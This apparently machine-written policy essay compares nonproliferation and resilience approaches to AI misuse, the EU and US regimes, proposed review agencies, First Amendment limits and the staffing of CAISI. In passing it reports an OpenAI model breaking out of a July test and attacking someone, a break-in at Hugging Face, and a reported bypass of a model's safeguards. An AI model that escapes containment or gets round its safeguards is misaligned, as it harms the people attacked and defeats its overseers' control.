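AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, in which governments keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals entirely. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes the three pillars of their plan: tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in safeguards that refuse to help with attacks. The case for the plan is that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people, so even a small leak could be disastrous if enough people want to carry one out.

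Toner accepts most of that reasoning but rejects permanent control as the goal, because it doesn't account for the difference between a frontier target and a fixed-capability target. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from using AI to make smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability that becomes cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

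Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare. Infrastructure operators could rebuild their defences, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Limited delays, such as keeping new models closed for a while, would lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would also lengthen it, because defenders could start preparing before the capability arrived.

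The recent lags are a problem for this plan. Toner wrote of a lag of months or years, and several of these preparations could take years. Six months is enough to warn power companies and repair the most important software, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner acknowledges that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, and that a new technique could suddenly turn models already in circulation into much better hackers. Short buffers make delays more valuable and make it more important to start preparing before a dangerous model exists.

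In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the CSET study) put more weight on resilience. They think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and fear that relying on it would make the damage worse when the controls fail. Their main example is the early internet, where worms and viruses caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. Automated tools have also found flaws for years, on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

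The comparison is less reassuring for models like GLM-5.3, because they can both find a flaw and build the attack, whereas someone using a tool that only finds flaws must still build the attack themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that access limits might help in the short run. Their case is stronger for biology. Someone who wants to poison people still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials no matter which model gave the advice.

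In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues similarly recommend measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. Co-author Markus Anderljung was also the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so supporting resilience does not imply opposing duties on developers.

Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that today's short window depends heavily on a few companies' decisions to publish weights, and that determined governments could prevent this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says policymakers in Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against one. An American ban alone would have done little, because the best open models are Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), an analysis of the national-security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight systems.

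If China alone stopped its developers from publishing models, the lag on Raschka's measure would double from about three months to six, because Amazon Ergo would then be the best open model. If both countries stopped new releases, restrictions could work for well over a year, and how long would depend more on cheaper training, distillation and theft. China's October draft would let officials keep a hacking model's weights in the country, so an agreement limited to the most dangerous models is at least possible. But it would have to include every other country able to build such a model, and there would be more developers to watch each year as training got cheaper. Permanent control would also become more difficult politically over time.

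Toner finds that many people who speak of nonproliferation want something more modest, such as a delay of a year or two. Project Glasswing and Executive Order 14409 apply the same idea with shorter delays. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a further delay is worth compared with spending the same effort on defence.

### Will the leaders stay ahead?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the leading companies' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep spending more. They measure ability by "loss", the error a model makes when predicting text, and use a formula in which extra compute reduces loss by less and less. They compare two developers that start with the same $1,000 budget and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The leading developer's spending grows about 3.6-fold each year, while the other's stays at $1,000.

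With the paper's main figures, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years, until the leader's loss is about 0.20 lower than the small developer's. After ten years the difference is only about 0.09, although the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They warn that limits on compute may not keep frontier capabilities scarce after this window.

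The argument has important limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability, especially in a contest such as hacking, where being slightly better may decide who wins. The formula also describes learning from a fixed body of text, but with reinforcement learning a model can acquire skills that the text does not contain. Much recent progress has come from this kind of training.

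The 2026 measurements do not clearly show that closed models' lead is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the lag and the doubling time stay the same, the difference will be about 5 hours when closed models can complete 12-hour tasks and 51 hours when they can complete 120-hour tasks. But Mozilla also finds that the task length for open models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and they will catch up if that continues.

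A lasting lead would help defenders, because they can use a stronger model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but only as part of a wider effort. Defenders still have to install the recommended fixes, and an old model that can help make a pathogen remains dangerous however good newer models become.

### What fast diffusion does to process rules

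Process rules also become somewhat less effective as capabilities spread. They bind developers that a regulator can identify, but it is hard to find someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards at home.

Compute thresholds cover a given capability for only a limited time. Suppose a capability first requires 4 × 10^26 FLOP and better algorithms halve that figure every 8 months. After 16 months, a developer could reproduce it with 10^26 FLOP, which would not exceed the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. After about 43 months, the compute required would no longer exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

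But process rules can take effect before release, when the information is most useful and only one or a few companies may have a dangerous ability. Under the EU Code, developers estimate when they will reach a higher tier of risk, and those estimates could provide the forecasts that Toner wants. If the AI Office told software maintainers or vaccine researchers what to expect, in terms general enough not to help attackers, they could start preparing before the first such model was on sale.

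The Code also covers the publication of weights, the decision that shortens the window most, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed it. Z.ai set the length of its own delay, and the two weeks it chose gave defenders little extra time.

Some process duties are useful even when a capability is no longer scarce. A rule requiring monitors during hacking tests could have protected Hugging Face in July even if every criminal already had a comparable model. But once training becomes cheap enough, a small developer below every threshold could run the same test without monitors.

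## What each approach asks of the state

A process-oriented regime needs officials who can write clear duties and check whether companies have met them, while an access-oriented regime needs officials who can judge which people or countries should have a model, often within days and partly on secret evidence. Different parts of government do these jobs, and each gains a different kind of power.

### Auditor, gatekeeper, customer and rival

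The EU's AI Office is the clearest example of the state as rule-maker and auditor. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers the office is meant to use in sequence, starting with requests for documents. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

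The US government plays more roles, and they can conflict. The Commerce Department decides who may have a model, the Pentagon buys models, and almost all US chip policy involves competing with China. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude made people doubt Commerce's motives in June. During that quarrel, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). In October, President Trump made Michael one of the four leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

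Four of the cases compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | June 2026 order | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A statute | A statute | A private letter under a 2018 export law | A presidential order that developers may decline to follow |
| Expertise needed | Testing models for many kinds of harm | Comparing a company's conduct with its own framework | Judging one bypass and who might exploit it | Measuring hacking ability |
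| What is public | The duties and the Code, but not the full reports | Frameworks and reports on new models | Nothing officially, though the press obtained the letter | The order, but not the benchmark, threshold or framework |
| Who can contest a decision | The developer, at the EU's Court of Justice | The developer, if the Attorney General sues | Unclear, since the only lawsuit ended without a ruling | The order gives nobody enforceable rights |
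| Who gains power | The Commission | Developers, who set their own standards, and the Attorney General | The Commerce Secretary | The NSA's director, and whoever helps to choose the partners |

An access-oriented approach can be open, although the two American access measures look secretive beside the two statutes. BIS publishes the formula for scoring a chip, so Nvidia can work out which products need a licence. China's chatbot filing rule is process-oriented, but a company has little chance of contesting it.

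Legal power does not always bring cooperation. RUSI reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. CAISI has no power to compel them, yet by Rasser's count it has done more than 40 evaluations. A body without legal power may learn more from companies that trust it, but it depends on their continued cooperation.

### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

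In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who prefer resilience to nonproliferation, judge how exceptional a measure is by three criteria. They ask whether it restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal procedure, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

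California's SB 53 has the first mark only weakly. It addresses disasters that have not happened, but it requires the developer to publish and report and still lets it release its model. Whether SB 53 has the second mark depends on the danger. If a criminal uses a model to make a weapon, the paperwork falls on a company that did not commit the crime, but the company bears much of the responsibility if its model breaks out of a test and attacks someone, as OpenAI's did in July. SB 53 lacks the third mark because it came after a veto, a public expert report and a vote of the legislature.

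Commerce issued the June order in response to a reported bypass, without pointing to any attack that had used it. The department did not publicly explain why it would be too risky to keep the model on sale while the bypass was being fixed. The order came in a private letter and took effect immediately, and the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers.

However, the marks are biased toward treating the developer mainly as the maker of a tool that others misuse, and the July break-in makes that picture less convincing. They also give little weight to the danger of having no power to intervene. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* raises this danger in discussing Anthropic's April decision to hold back Mythos Preview. The decision looked sensible, but no government could have stopped the company from choosing otherwise. The essay proposes a legal power to pause a deployment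 when a model crosses a harm threshold like the one in SB 53.

A pause under such a law could restrict a model as severely as the June order did. It would have the first two marks but not the third, because Congress would have set the threshold and the procedure. The law would therefore do better on Kapoor and Narayanan's test, even if the customers lost as much.

They do not regard every access limit as extreme. They call chip controls "a modest intervention" and, before Trump signed his June order, put the rumoured voluntary reviews low on their scale. They say governments turn to stronger measures because resilience needs money from Congress and the cooperation of many agencies, schools, hospitals and companies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They add that such restrictions are morally satisfying because they burden the companies that create the risk.

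### Securitization, one step at a time

Securitization is a term from security studies. RUSI defines it as recasting an issue as a threat to survival so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. RUSI sees signs of it in the vocabulary of "capabilities" and "control", and in Britain's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute.

Each developer negotiates access with Washington alone, so a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse them. RUSI worries that this lets the government shape what a company sells, which it calls capture. The label "trusted partner" does not specify what a partner may do with a model, and RUSI regards it as a political label used in place of a technical one. RUSI would replace it with published levels of access. Following long-standing rules of information security,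 each person would get only the access the task requires and lose it when the task is done. Officials would then have to show that a cyber review needs 30 days, a period that may simply reflect what they managed to negotiate.

Countries outside the circle of access are already looking for alternatives. After the June shutdown, companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a British "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither project began only because of the shutdown, but a government that has seen an ally switch off a model overnight has good reason to want its own.

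In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht expects the process to go much further and divides it into three stages. In the early stage, which he thinks the United States has reached, no law compels developers to consult officials, but they do so because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. In the middle stage, officials would discourage open-weight models through government purchasing rules and quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host them. The NSA, which decides which closed models count as covered, would not need to block a release because it could delay one by taking longer over the tests. By the late stage, the president could use existing export and defence-production laws to turn a private developer into something close to a government body.

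Leicht does not think this requires a plan or bad motives. In this account, an incident frightens officials into overreacting, protest makes them retreat part of the way, and the powers they keep become the starting point next time. The June order fits this well, because Commerce withdrew it after 18 days but Anthropic's promise of earlier government access to future models stayed in place. The chip controls fit less well, because they show that officials do give up powers, at least when large exports are at stake. The Trump administration repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and allowed more sales to China.

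The soft nationalization thesis makes a related forecast, that the US government will come to control frontier developers without owning them. A full takeover would be difficult because companies such as Microsoft and Google are enormous and have built frontier AI into the rest of their business. But officials could get most of what they want by adding requirements one at a time, such as monitors inside the company, limits on customers, security clearances for staff, and perhaps a government shareholding. The government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have looked favourably on stakes in AI companies.

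The thesis may give too little weight to fear. An administration convinced that a superintelligent system was months away might take over the companies outright despite the legal and financial obstacles. Even a gradual increase in state control could leave a developer with little independence, whoever owned its shares.

Leicht thinks the security concerns are too real to oppose outright, so he wants to distribute the resulting power. He would keep civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, because Congress and the public can see more of what they do. He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act, because he fears that a law written in a panic would give the executive even more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and an incident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board,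 which can subpoena evidence but does not regulate. He would build up outside evaluators until they are better than the NSA at testing models, so that intelligence agencies could no longer claim that only they have the expertise.

### Where the security officials are right

That last proposal is limited because a private evaluator without clearance cannot test whether a model gives useful advice about nuclear weapons. A tester must know which details are correct, and the law keeps many of them secret. Such an evaluator also cannot know what intelligence agencies know about who is trying to obtain this advice.

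There is a precedent for secrecy in nuclear physics. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study that supports restricting dangerous models, note that physicists began withholding research before any government required it. One of the papers they held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the result might have changed the German programme. Similarly, describing a working bypass helps anyone who wants to use it, and publishing a secret hacking test would let developers train their models to score below the threshold.

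Speed matters too, because legislatures often act only after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. If legislatures wait for an equivalent AI disaster, thousands of people could die before they act.

Leicht dislikes the likely outcome but sets out the officials' reasoning fairly. Officials ask whether someone can distil a hosted model, get past its safeguards or steal its weights. Companies can honestly answer only that it would take time or that there will probably be few bypasses, which won't reassure someone whose job is to prevent an attack.

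These arguments justify secret evidence, government testers with clearances and an emergency power, but not a secret standard. Officials can publish what kinds of findings would lead them to restrict a model without revealing the techniques behind those findings, and a judge can examine classified material in private.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* takes a similar position from the industry's side. It criticizes the power to control exports as a "black box" that operates alongside ordinary AI rules, and calls for the same standards to apply to both.

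### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. He accepts that the government must sometimes restrict a model, but wants Congress to create an agency to investigate and a separate legal power to act on its findings. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to issue a full written determination within 30 days.

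The response would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review |

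The burden of proof would rest on the government. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

If the agency had existed on 12 June, when Commerce acted on Amazon's report, it would have had until 15 June to decide whether the bypass was real and how much it added to what attackers could already do. It could have compared the bypass with its own test results from before the launch. If Anthropic was right that other models already offered the same help, the agency would have found that the bypass was narrow, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic wrote a patch.

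The design works less well if the bypass is severe. Attackers could use it for up to three days while the agency checked the claim, unless the agency acted sooner. If the agency wrongly judged the threat acute, its temporary order could outlast the 18-day shutdown, because the agency might not issue its written determination for another 30 days. A shorter deadline for total bans would help.

Like the voluntary reviews, the agency's review begins when a developer plans a release, so it would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face unless Congress had extended it to risky internal tests. Open-weight models are another gap, because most of the remedies would be useless once the weights were published and the agency would have no authority over a developer in China.

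Rasser expects the objection that industry or politicians will capture the agency. He answers that the June order already looked like capture, since a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown. He proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, several competing evaluators, conflict-of-interest rules, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. These protections are sensible, but a fixed term protects an official only if the president cannot dismiss them early, and Rasser does not explain how to ensure that.

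He hopes other countries would come to accept the agency's findings. Their companies could then avoid a separate review in each country, and American developers could advertise the approval abroad. That would reduce the exclusion RUSI describes. But those governments would have to trust a reviewer whose government competes with them for chips, companies and military advantage.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

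Any American rule that requires permission before a developer publishes weights will face the objection that it is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. US courts are much more suspicious of such bans than of penalties after publication. The objection applies to Rasser's review and to a licence like the one the four senators proposed in 2024, whether the aim is safety or national security.

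The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that the licensing rules stopped him from teaching and publishing his academic work. A federal court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. Two later appeals decisions, *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, protected what code expresses to people but gave the government more room to regulate what it does when run. Kapoor and Narayanan note that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the encryption limits.

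Mark and Scher distinguish model weights from training algorithms, which the First Amendment probably protects because programmers read and discuss them. Nobody discusses billions of weights one by one, and their purpose is to give instructions to a computer. That makes them more like object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to treat as speech. However, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the status of software remains unsettled.

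A developer could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so restricting the weights limits what users can write and read even if the weights are not speech. The Supreme Court has protected an audience's right to receive information, including propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher accept part of this argument, since they expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help.

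They still think a licensing system could survive. Courts treat a direct ban on publishing particular information as a classic prior restraint, and the government must show that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. Secrecy rules for AI research would probably have to meet that test. A general approval scheme for models would be an administrative restraint, which would face an easier test if it had proper procedural safeguards. Clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge could therefore determine whether the law stands, as well as reassure companies. The design of Rasser's agency includes all three, while Executive Order 14409 would have a classified threshold and no right of appeal if officials made it compulsory in its present form.

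Congress would also have to act. According to Rasser, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic importance, and it relied on this major questions doctrine when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Legion LegalTech invoked the same doctrine against the June order and also cited the emergency-powers law's exemption for informational materials. The court never ruled on either argument.

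### The people available to do the work

All these designs assume an expert agency. The three most relevant bodies differ greatly in size:

| | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | About 30 | $10 million to $11 million a year |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | About eight times CAISI's |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140, including over 40 on AI safety | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 |

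The British staffing figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The comparison of its budget with CAISI's comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU numbers come from a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. These numbers make the EU look somewhat better staffed for safety work than it is, because most of the AI Office's staff do not work on safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

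CAISI's funding is small. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the minimum useful budget at $26 million a year, and Rasser cites its estimate of $84 million for a properly equipped centre. The White House seems to agree that the centre needs more. Its 2027 budget request would give CAISI $28 million, partly to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of CAISI's parent agency from about $844 million to $729 million.

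Independence may be harder to secure than funding. ABC News reports that CAISI's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the parent agency has filled in since. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out after that letter, but ABC News reported in November that publication had stopped.

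By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some people think this will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften a finding to please the industry, and outsiders will struggle to detect this if the centre no longer publishes its work.

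A weak agency affects the two approaches differently. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so the review is binding only if CAISI has the capacity to finish it in time. Too few staff would make a process-oriented rule lenient. An access-oriented order can still be severe, because Lutnick needed only a letter to take two models off the market. But a short-staffed government loses the ability to tell whether such a restriction is necessary. A government that neglects its experts may therefore be able to act quickly only through blunt restrictions.

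*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building government capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. A House committee took a small step in that direction in June by advancing Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still control what the centre finds and what the public learns unless the statute also protected the director and required publication.
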